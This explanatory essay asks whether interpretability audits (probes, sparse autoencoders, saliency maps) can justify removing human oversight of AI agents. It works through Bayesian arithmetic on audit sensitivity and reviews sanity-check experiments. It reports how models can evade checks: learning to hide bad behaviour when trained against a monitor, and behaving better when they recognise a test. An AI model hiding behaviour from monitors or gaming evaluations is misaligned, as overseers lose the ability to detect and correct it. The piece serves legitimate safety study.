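# When interpretability findings justify deploying an AI system without supervision

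## Interpretability findings and the decision to deploy without supervision

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Some methods explain single decisions without examining the model's internals, while others examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. An interpretability finding is a claim about the causes of a model's behaviour based on one of these methods. Most uses of such findings, such as tracking down a bug or choosing better training data, are low-risk. A favourable finding can also serve as the argument for unsupervised deployment, in which no person approves the system's actions or watches them with the power to stop them in time.

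In two hypothetical cases, someone must decide whether to remove a human check on an AI system. In the first, an investment firm has a bot that trades with the firm's own money, and a trader has confirmed every order for six months. The firm's analysts have run an explanation method over several thousand of those orders. The inputs that drove them were recent price movement, the depth of the order book, and the gap between buying and selling prices, all of which a trader would recognise. In the second case, a company uses a language model agent (a program in which a language model picks steps and carries them out with software tools) to handle supplier invoices. The agent can read mail, query the accounts database and release payments, and a clerk approves each payment. An outside auditor has examined the model's internal values and found no sign of deception.

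In a survey of financial firms by two UK regulators, 80% of respondents had AI agents in use but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, including in planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed figures come from 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

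### Degrees of supervision

Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from there to the levels now in use for driving automation. For the bot and the invoice agent, four degrees matter:

1. A person approves each action before it takes effect.
2. A person watches the system work and can stop it.
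3. Only automated monitors watch, such as software that blocks any order above a size limit, or a second model that screens each command.
4. Nothing watches, though logs may let someone reconstruct events afterwards.

A deployment is unsupervised if it has only automated monitoring or no monitoring at all. Human supervision can also provide little protection. If a trading bot sends forty orders a second, a trader with a stop button can limit the total loss but cannot prevent any single bad order.

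Published scales divide the range into different numbers of levels. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has four levels of human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, from the user as operator, who directs the work, to the user as observer, who has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. Both scales grade an agent by what its user does, so two agents can be at the same level even if one is subject to strict automated checks and the other to none.

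Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each step. There are therefore usually options between full supervision and none. The investment firm could drop approval for small orders and keep it for large ones. The company could let the agent pay known suppliers up to £500 and send everything else to the clerk.

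How much a firm loses by dropping human approval depends on how well the approval worked. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began replacing user approval with a classifier by default for many users of its programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had been reviewing commands one at a time and approving 97% of them. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

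These are a company's own figures about its own product, and testers in a mock environment had less to lose than a trader guarding real money, so 13.6% may well understate what a careful reviewer catches. The comparison is still the right one, because the relevant baseline is the check as people actually perform it. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that is usually right, and suggests that firms track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Anthropic based its argument on deliberate attacks by testers, the trial, and a re-grading of real sessions, and did not include an explanation of why the model chooses its commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and those changes are much closer to what the bot and the invoice agent do than routine coding is.

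Users can stop approving each of an agent's actions and still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

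### What the methods output

The methods differ in the access they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal values. The difference matters commercially because third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that surveyed firms rate as most material, according to Lewis Silkin. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article on the same survey, reports that 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of those third-party systems, while 81% rely mainly on the vendor's assurances. Many firms that want a white-box finding will therefore have to rely on one they cannot check themselves.

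Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, and its best-known forms need only black-box access. SHAP, which is based on cooperative game theory, gives each input its average contribution over all the sequences in which the inputs could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. If the trading bot's baseline "buy" score is 0.50 and one order scored 0.80, SHAP might attribute the 0.30 difference to order-book depth (+0.20), price movement (+0.15) and the price gap (−0.05). LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour near one case. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), by Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, gives loan approval as a typical use of feature attribution, with scores for income, debt and credit history. The paper adds that these methods often miss the deeper causal structure of a neural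 network.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's internal values. Researchers collect texts that people have labelled, such as honest and deceptive statements, record the model's internal values on each, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. For a new message from the invoice agent, the probe returns one number, such as a 3% score for deception. A good probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it when it acts.

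Sparse autoencoders look for many properties at once, without anyone naming them in advance. Let x be the list of internal values at one point in the model. The autoencoder computes h = ReLU(W_enc x + b), a much longer list in which ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and then rebuilds the original as x′ = W_dec h. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises activity spread over many components, and α sets the balance. The components arrive without names, so another language model usually reads the texts on which a component is most active and proposes a label. Tatsat and Shater used an autoencoder with 16,384 components on Google's Gemma-2B model. Their output for financial material is a ranked list: a component for "phrases related to financial terms and information" at an average strength of 10.8, one for market statistics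 at 7.9, and so on down. The same list has a component for cholesterol-lowering drugs at 1.1, a fair warning against taking labels too literally.

Steering is an experiment in which the researcher adds an amount Δh to chosen components, so that the model continues from W_dec(h + Δh), and compares its behaviour before and after. Tatsat and Shater asked a model to rate the sentiment of a sentence about a company whose revenue had dropped but which had secured financing and cut its debt. The unsteered model gave 3, meaning mixed. It gave 4 after they increased a component for credit ratings and financial recovery. This comparison is limited causal evidence. It shows that a large increase in the component changes the answer, but the component might matter much less in normal operation.

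Lastly, many models write out their reasoning before they act. The invoice agent might write that the amount matches the purchase order and the supplier is on the approved list, so payment can go ahead. This is the easiest output to read, but it may leave out what determined the decision. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models often did not reveal that they had used a hint.

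### Four claims that a favourable report might support

Suppose that every output looks good. People who argue for removing the human check may then have any of these claims in mind, and they often slide from one to the next:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model really computed.
2. The model uses acceptable reasons on the cases examined.
3. The model has no serious hidden fault, a defect that ordinary testing has not shown.
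4. The deployed system, with its code, data feeds and permissions, is safe.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model requires an intervention. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the components that an explanation names and checking that the predicted change follows while unrelated behaviour stays the same. The explanation should also outperform rival explanations and remain stable across random seeds and small changes of input. A simple first check for the bot is to replay old orders with a thinner order book and see whether the "buy" score falls as the attribution implies. It isn't enough for the explanation to sound plausible to a trader, since a readable explanation can be wrong about the model.

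A faithful explanation may still reveal that the model relies on a bad reason, and the analysts need a standard from outside the model to recognize it. For example, "recent price movement" is a bad reason for a trade if the historical data included prices stamped a moment after each order, because the bot then learned from information it won't have when it trades. Someone who knows the market and the data has to check for this.

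The word "bias" also causes confusion when judging whether a system's reasons are acceptable, because it has two meanings. It can mean unequal treatment of groups, as when the invoice agent holds back payments to small foreign suppliers more often than their records warrant. In statistics, it means systematic error in prediction, which does not average out. A bot that underestimates its trading costs by 0.02% on every order is biased in this sense, though it treats no group unfairly.

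An interpretability finding may not show whether a model's decisions are fair. Tatsat and Shater, for example, built a bias detector that measures what share of a model's active components relate to bias, and they tried it on sentences they had made up. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" scored 0.41 and was flagged, while a neutral sentence about income and debt scored 0.25 and passed. The score measures the language of an application, not whether the model would refuse women more loans. An auditor would have to compare decisions across groups to find that out. Even equal results would not show that the model's reasoning is fair, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

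It is much harder to justify inferring "no serious hidden fault" from "acceptable on these cases". Several thousand orders from six calm months provide almost no evidence about how the bot would behave on a day when the exchange halts trading. A probe for deception provides no evidence about faults that don't involve deception. Supporting this claim requires a search that covers unfamiliar conditions and uses a method whose record at finding faults is known.

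Two numbers describe that record. Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that an audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. If an audit examines 20 faulty models and flags 15, its sensitivity is 75%. If it also flags 8 of 80 sound models, its false-alarm rate is 10%. The other 5 faulty models get a clean result, meaning that the audit reports no fault, as do the other 72 sound ones. Anthropic's 89% is also a sensitivity, but for commands instead of whole systems, and it doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier also blocks. Researchers need models with known faults to measure sensitivity, so they plant faults in some models. How far a clean result should lower the estimate of risk depends on both rates and on how common faults were to begin with. Orgad and colleagues write that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms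 is "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

A system can be unsafe even if its model is faultless. IMDA lists an agent's parts as the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, communication protocols, controls and logs, and an interpretability finding concerns mainly the model. The bot can reason correctly from a price feed that froze ten minutes ago. The invoice agent's login may let it edit suppliers' bank details, which nobody intended. To catch such problems, an auditor needs access to code, documentation, data and deployment details, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and the firm needs to test the assembled system. The evidence also goes out of date. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy that would need renewal whenever its tools or environment changed, and a safety claim about the whole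 system needs renewal after the same changes.

Konrad and colleagues argue that interpretability should not be the deciding test. They would grant permission for a particular use of a model and require six things: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal, and a way to withdraw permission. Each scores 0 or 1 and the lowest score decides, so strong interpretability evidence cannot make up for a missing monitoring plan. The scheme is a proposal from a position paper and has not been validated. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants similarly favoured more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the wider system. The summary describes the traditional focus on a model's inner workings as no longer tenable for increasingly complex models.

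On this view, a system can be safe enough even if nobody can explain the model. Examples may include a trading bot with small position limits and a hard cap on daily losses, or an agent that can pay only small sums to verified accounts. The argument depends on someone being able to check the outputs or contain the damage. Where neither is possible, Orgad and colleagues object, with good reason, that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, which outside tests cannot fully establish. Interpretability evidence therefore matters most where limits are loose and mistakes are hard to reverse. Those deployments also need evidence that the model has no serious hidden fault, which is the claim current methods are least able to support.

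## How much a clean or alarming finding should change the estimate of risk

A clean audit result is evidence that a model has no serious hidden fault only if faulty models are less likely than sound ones to get that result. An audit that never flags anything gives every model a clean result, so its results provide no evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change in the risk estimate. The calculation requires the audit's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate, and the prior, which is the estimated probability of a serious hidden fault before the audit.

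### Updating on the result of one audit

The rule is simplest in odds. If the chance of a fault is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. After the audit, the odds become

odds before × P(result | faulty model) / P(result | sound model)

where P(result | faulty model) is the probability of getting that result if the model is faulty. With sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the fraction is (1 − s)/(1 − f) for a clean result and s/f for an alarm.

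Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the company with the invoice agent puts the prior probability of a fault at 10%, and that its auditor's method has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.3/0.9, or one third. The odds fall from 1/9 to 1/27, and the probability falls from 10% to about 3.6%. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1, or seven, which raises them from 1/9 to 7/9 and the probability to about 44%.

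Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a serious hidden fault and 900 are sound. The audit flags 70 of the faulty models and 90 of the sound ones, so 70 of its 160 alarms are correct, or 44%. It gives clean results to 30 faulty models and 810 sound ones, so 30 of the 840 models with clean results are faulty, or 3.6%. More than half of the alarms are false because sound models outnumber faulty ones nine to one, even though the audit flags only one sound model in ten.

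The false-alarm rate hardly affects the value of a clean result. Cutting it from 10% to zero would lower the chance of a fault after a clean result only from 3.6% to 3.2%, though it would make an alarm conclusive. Anyone who wants to use a clean result to remove a human check should therefore ask about sensitivity first.

The prior matters a great deal too. With the same audit and different priors, the results are:

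| Chance of a fault before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 75% |

Two people who agree completely about the quality of an audit can still end up with risk estimates nearly forty times apart if one started at 1% and the other at 30%. For a familiar kind of trading bot, the record of similar bots can supply a prior, but a new language model may have no comparable record. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that an argument can rest on direct measurements of the system where uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments where it is extreme. A 10% prior for a new model is probably closer to a structural or theoretical argument than to a measurement.

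An alarm is a reason to investigate. Suppose that the auditor follows one up with a steering experiment that confirms 80% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If the experiment confirms the fault, the chance rises from 44% to about 93%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 14%, which is still higher than it was before anyone audited the model. (This assumes that the errors of the two tests are unrelated.)

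Retraining the model until the audit stops finding a problem is a much worse response. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) warns that using a monitor as a training signal could teach a system to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. The audit would then be less sensitive than it was when measured, by an unknown amount.

### When the remaining risk is low enough

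Whether 3.6% is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of dropping the human check if the model is sound, and L the loss if it is faulty. Dropping the check pays on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which is the same as

p/(1 − p) < B/L

The odds of a fault must be below the benefit divided by the loss. If a fault would do damage only some of the time, the loss is the damage multiplied by the chance that the fault causes it.

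Suppose that the invoice agent would save £40,000 a year of the clerk's time, and that a serious fault would cost £4 million. Deploying is then worthwhile on average only if the odds of a fault are below 1/100. The clean result left them at 1/27, so the company would lose about £104,000 on average by deploying. To bring the odds from 1/9 to below 1/100, a clean result must multiply them by less than 0.09. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and sensitivity s, this requires (1 − s)/0.9 < 0.09, so the sensitivity must be at least about 92%.

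The trading bot can be a much easier case. Say that removing the trader's approval is worth £200,000 a year, and a hard cap stops the bot for good once it has lost £1 million. The loss is then at most 5 times the benefit, so the odds of a fault need to be below 1/5. They were already 1/9 before any audit, so the firm can justify deployment with the cap and without a clean result. An alarming result would change the decision, because it would raise the odds to 7/9.

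An audit of the bot may still be worth paying for. Deploying without one is worth £80,000 on average. If the firm audits first and deploys only after a clean result, the average rises to £132,000 because the audit catches some of the faulty bots, so any audit that costs less than £52,000 pays for itself.

With these assumed rates, a clean result can change the firm's decision from "no" to "yes" only if the loss is between 9 and 27 times the benefit, and an alarm can change it from "yes" to "no" only if the loss is between about 1.3 and 9 times the benefit. Outside those ranges, the firm would make the same decision whatever the auditor reported.

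The argument for the bot depends on the cap. If the cap failed in one of every hundred cases of a faulty bot, and the loss was then £200 million, the average loss from a fault would be about £3 million, or 15 times the benefit. The prior risk of a fault would no longer be low enough to justify deploying the bot without the clean result. Testing the cap is probably a better use of the firm's money, since engineers can test a small piece of ordinary code directly but can't do the same to show that a model has no hidden fault.

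This rule simplifies the decision by assigning the same loss to every serious fault, ignoring any special aversion to ruin, and allowing only two choices when a firm could also deploy in stages. Barrett and colleagues call a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is untrue but true enough for the decision at hand, and they want decision-makers to show that each one qualifies. Treating all faults alike is probably true enough for a capped bot, where the worst outcomes cause similar losses. It's much less suitable for an agent that could either pay a supplier twice or send the company's whole balance to a fraudster.

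### How many planted faults it takes to prove a sensitivity

A firm that relies on a sensitivity of 92% needs evidence for that number from tests on planted faults. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of catching all n independent planted faults is sⁿ. If the test catches all n, the usual 95% lower bound on s is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n).

An auditor who catches 20 out of 20 planted faults has therefore shown a sensitivity of only about 86%. At that sensitivity, a clean result would leave a 1.7% chance that the invoice agent has a fault, but the company needs that chance to be below 1%. To meet that limit, the auditor would have to show a sensitivity of 92%, which takes about 36 catches out of 36, or 56 out of 57 if the auditor misses one.

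The requirement grows quickly with the stakes. With the same 10% prior and 10% false-alarm rate:

| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Sensitivity needed | Planted faults to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 20 | 60% | 6 |
| 100 | 92% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 369 |

Barrett and colleagues describe a similar jump in engineering generally, where moving from everyday reliability to aviation-level reliability takes far more rigour and evidence.

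A decision about average outcomes should use the average estimate of sensitivity, rather than a stricter lower bound, if the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults that arise by accident. An auditor who initially considered every sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally likely would then have an average estimate of about 95% after finding 20 out of 20, and the invoice agent would pass. But there are good reasons to doubt that the sample is fair, because people choose which faults to plant and can only plant the kinds they have thought of. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. The detector would do extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The lower bound leaves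 some room for this problem, but planting more faults would not remove it.

Planted faults also need to differ from each other. If 36 faults are six types with six minor variations each, and the audit catches either all or none of a type, a perfect record amounts to only 6 out of 6, and the lower bound on the audit's detection rate falls from 92% to 61%.

Black-box testing also requires large samples. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. For 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Needing 30,000 trials but only 36 audits doesn't mean that interpretability takes less work, because the trials measure how often one system fails, while the audits measure how often an audit catches a faulty system. Each audit also requires someone to prepare a faulty model and someone else to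 audit it without knowing what is wrong.

It is also hard to make the trials independent. A trading bot could place 30,000 orders in one calm month, but most would repeat the same conditions. A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that the rate was about 8% after researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Running more of the original tests would have increased confidence in the zero rate without correcting the error.

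### Why two clean results may be worth little more than one

Further audits can make up for a weak one if their errors are independent. Two such audits, each with a sensitivity of 70%, would both miss a faulty model with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Two clean results would then lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.2%, and a third would lower it to 0.4%, which is low enough for the invoice agent.

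Independence is a strong assumption. The correct probability that both audits miss a fault is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

and the second term can be much higher than 30% if the audits share a blind spot. Suppose that 20% of serious faults are invisible to any method that relies on a particular sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder has no component for them. Two audits use it, and each catches 87.5% of the other faults, so each has an overall sensitivity of 70%, as before. Both now miss a faulty model 21% of the time. After two clean results the chance of a fault is 2.8%, more than twice what multiplication would suggest. Further audits of the same kind cannot raise the combined sensitivity above 80%, so they will never reach the 92% that the invoice agent needs.

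A weaker method with different blind spots can provide more evidence than a stronger one with similar blind spots. If the second audit caught only half of all faults, but its misses were independent of the first audit's, two clean results would leave a 2.0% chance of a fault. Auditors can test for independence by running both methods on the same planted faults and counting the ones that both miss.

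Two probes may share blind spots because they learned from the same labelled examples of deception, and two teams may share them because they practised on the same planted faults. For this reason, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the people who attack a system's safeguards separate from those who build them. They also suggest using outside partners. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of the field, is concerned about using AI systems to automate interpretability. He expects that many ways of coping with an untrustworthy AI auditor would make the failures of interpretability more correlated with those of other safety methods.

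### Whether interpretability can become reliable enough

Researchers disagree about whether any interpretability method will ever be sensitive enough for high-stakes deployment. The best-known optimist is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he described the goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He gave high-stakes finance as an example of a field that avoids AI because nobody can fully set limits on a system's behaviour.

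Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features (internal patterns that correspond to concepts) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of them at most, and a clean result based on those features would be weak evidence about the rest. In 2026 Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow the cyber risks that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had already made evident. If that's right, developers may need a highly sensitive scan before one exists.

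For safety, people want to be able to claim that a model will never lie, but machine learning normally measures average performance on a particular range of inputs. Olah suggests that a complete list of a model's features, a more ambitious goal than a scan, might make such a claim possible. If everything the model does is built from features on the list, then someone who checks them all has covered its behaviour on every input, including inputs that no tester has thought of, and would not need to estimate a sensitivity from a sample. Olah calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and says it has a significant chance of not working.

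Checking every feature in a model could rule out danger only if the list of features were complete and the features accounted for everything that matters in the model. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of these assumptions are probably true, but that the strong versions, which this method needs, are probably false. A model could also combine harmless features in a harmful way, so that each one passes inspection separately. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could argue that advanced AI is safe, rates interpretability arguments as potentially strong in principle but only weak to moderate in practice. Even if an argument of this kind were good, the tools might have too low a resolution to detect the dangerous reasoning.

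Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar judgement in 2025. They write that interpretability "currently seems very far" from the confidence needed to be a major part of the case for deployment, and that checking every feature is probably unachievable with current techniques. They rank methods by how much confidence each can provide, with probes at the low end. Experiments that intervene on the model provide more, but their results are hard to interpret when backup components take over from a disabled one. Analysis of the model's weights can provide high confidence, but researchers had done it only on toy language models. Low confidence is acceptable for other purposes, such as debugging or a first monitor that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a better one.

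In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It cited disappointing progress by its own researchers and others. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced a model's internal values with significant errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. The team had also predicted that probes built on autoencoder components would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The team does not rule out that others could succeed with more time and investment, and it still uses autoencoders to discover things that nobody thought to look for.

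Neel Nanda, who leads that team, made a more general argument in a personal essay soon after Amodei's. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that neither interpretability nor black-box testing will provide them for systems far more capable than people. His main reason is that it is hard to prove something is absent. If researchers look for deception in a model and find none, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. Much of a model may consist of a long tail of odd, half-learned rules that no simple explanation covers. Nanda is more hopeful about finding misalignment where it exists. He expects an alarming finding to change the odds of misalignment a lot and a clean one to change them only a little.

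One commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove that nothing is hiding in a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they addressed. Nanda added that a reconstruction could carry over unwanted behaviour without anyone noticing, and that many parts that make sense separately might still combine in unexpected ways. The proposal is logically sound, but it depends on a level of understanding that nobody has come close to.

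Another reply was that researchers may not have to check everything, because a very capable model will either help its developers align its successors or deceive them while pursuing other aims. Researchers would then only need to use interpretability to tell whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This simplification assumes that there are only two stable outcomes, and it leaves out faults that involve no deception.

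A third reply pointed to a probe that detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. That figure measures performance on a set of test examples, not the share of faulty models that an audit catches. An audit that caught 95% of faulty models and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones would be enough for the invoice agent, because a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.6%. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

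The strongest objection to Nanda is that black-box tests can't replace interpretability either. If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test, only information from inside the model could distinguish them. Nanda still supports using interpretability. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says he is a convert to probes, which he finds simple and boring but effective, and argues for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. This fits the arithmetic of combined audits, provided that the methods miss different problems.

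People disagree partly because they use different standards. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If that were an audit's sensitivity, then with the 10% prior and 10% false-alarm rate used above, a clean result could justify deployment even if the loss from a fault were about 8,000 times the benefit. Proving that sensitivity would require the audit to catch nearly 3,000 planted faults without a miss. Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems could mean a sensitivity only a little above 50%, which would be enough for losses of up to about 16 times the benefit. For the invoice agent, the loss would be 100 times the benefit, so its audit needs to be more sensitive than Amodei's goal guarantees but can fall well short of Nanda's standard. The capped trading bot doesn't need an audit that meets either standard.

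## Experiments on explanation methods and on the people who read them

An explanation method that gives much the same output for every model can't provide evidence that a particular model is sound. Researchers can easily test for this by destroying what a model has learned, running the method again and checking whether the explanation changes.

Because someone still has to read the explanation and make a decision, other experiments test whether people who see explanations reject faulty models more often than people who don't.

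### Saliency maps of randomised models

Feature attribution for images usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation. More elaborate methods often produce cleaner pictures, and researchers often relied on the pictures' appeal to guide the design of these methods.

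Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on saliency methods. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the models had learned was left. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That model could only guess on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

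Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the model's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. In the first test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may easily conclude that the model recognised the bird.

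Several other methods, including integrated gradients, roughly multiply the gradient by the image. If a pixel is zero, its score is zero whatever the model does, so a map of a white digit on a black background looks like a digit even if the gradient is noise. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. An analyst who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the signs of the scores had changed completely, and that the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

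The investment firm could run the second test on its trading bot. It would train a copy of the bot on the same market data with the outcomes shuffled, leaving nothing to learn, and then explain the copy's orders with the same method. If price movement, order-book depth and the price gap ranked highest again, the trader's approval of the original explanation would be very little evidence that it was accurate.

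*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the verdict on Guided BackProp. It used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to predict the digit and another to predict the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Guided BackProp did this as well as plain gradients, and its maps for the trained models looked different from its maps for a random model. A failed test may therefore reflect the task as well as the method. The paper still accepts that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

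### Randomisation tests on sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders got similar scores for reconstruction and for automated interpretability, which measures how well a written label predicts when a component is active. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into similar internal values, which may be enough to give a component a sensible label.

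*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, gave more encouraging results. Autoencoders fitted to a trained model did much better than those fitted to a random one in most tests that used labelled data, including sparse probing, which tests whether a few components are enough to identify a concept. Part of the gap came from the models themselves, since an ordinary probe was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Automated interpretability scores, which are used to check the labels given to components, were only slightly better for the trained model. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a list of labelled components.

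Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Each component has a direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction, and an activation pattern, which is the set of contexts that trigger it. One design fixed the directions at random values, another did the same to the encoder weights that determine the activation patterns, and a third let the directions move only slightly from a random start. If the usual scores measure real discovery, these versions should do much worse than a fully trained autoencoder. The main results on Google's Gemma-2-2B were close:

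| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing tests whether changing a component produces a targeted change in the model. Of the tests, it comes closest to checking faithfulness, and the partly random versions did slightly better on it.

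The third design is less random than it sounds, because its directions could still change during training. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, almost every pair of directions is nearly at right angles, so this left a fair amount of room for learning. The experiment shows that an auditor can't use good scores on these tests as proof that the components are the model's own concepts, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

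Korznikov and colleagues also tested four leading types of autoencoder on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about 20 active features. They then trained the autoencoders on this data and counted how many true features each one recovered. When all features were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance in the data.

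Real features vary widely in how often they occur, so in a second version the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, the other three recovered 7–9%, and nearly all the features they found were common.

The artificial data was simpler than a language model, and TopK's large advantage suggests that better designs could help. But the bias towards common features is a serious problem for an audit. If the invoice agent misbehaves only when a supplier has changed its bank details that morning, the relevant feature is probably rare. An autoencoder could have no component for that feature and still reconstruct the model's internal values well on ordinary invoices, so the auditor would see a clean result whether or not the fault was there.

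### Autoencoders compared with simple probes

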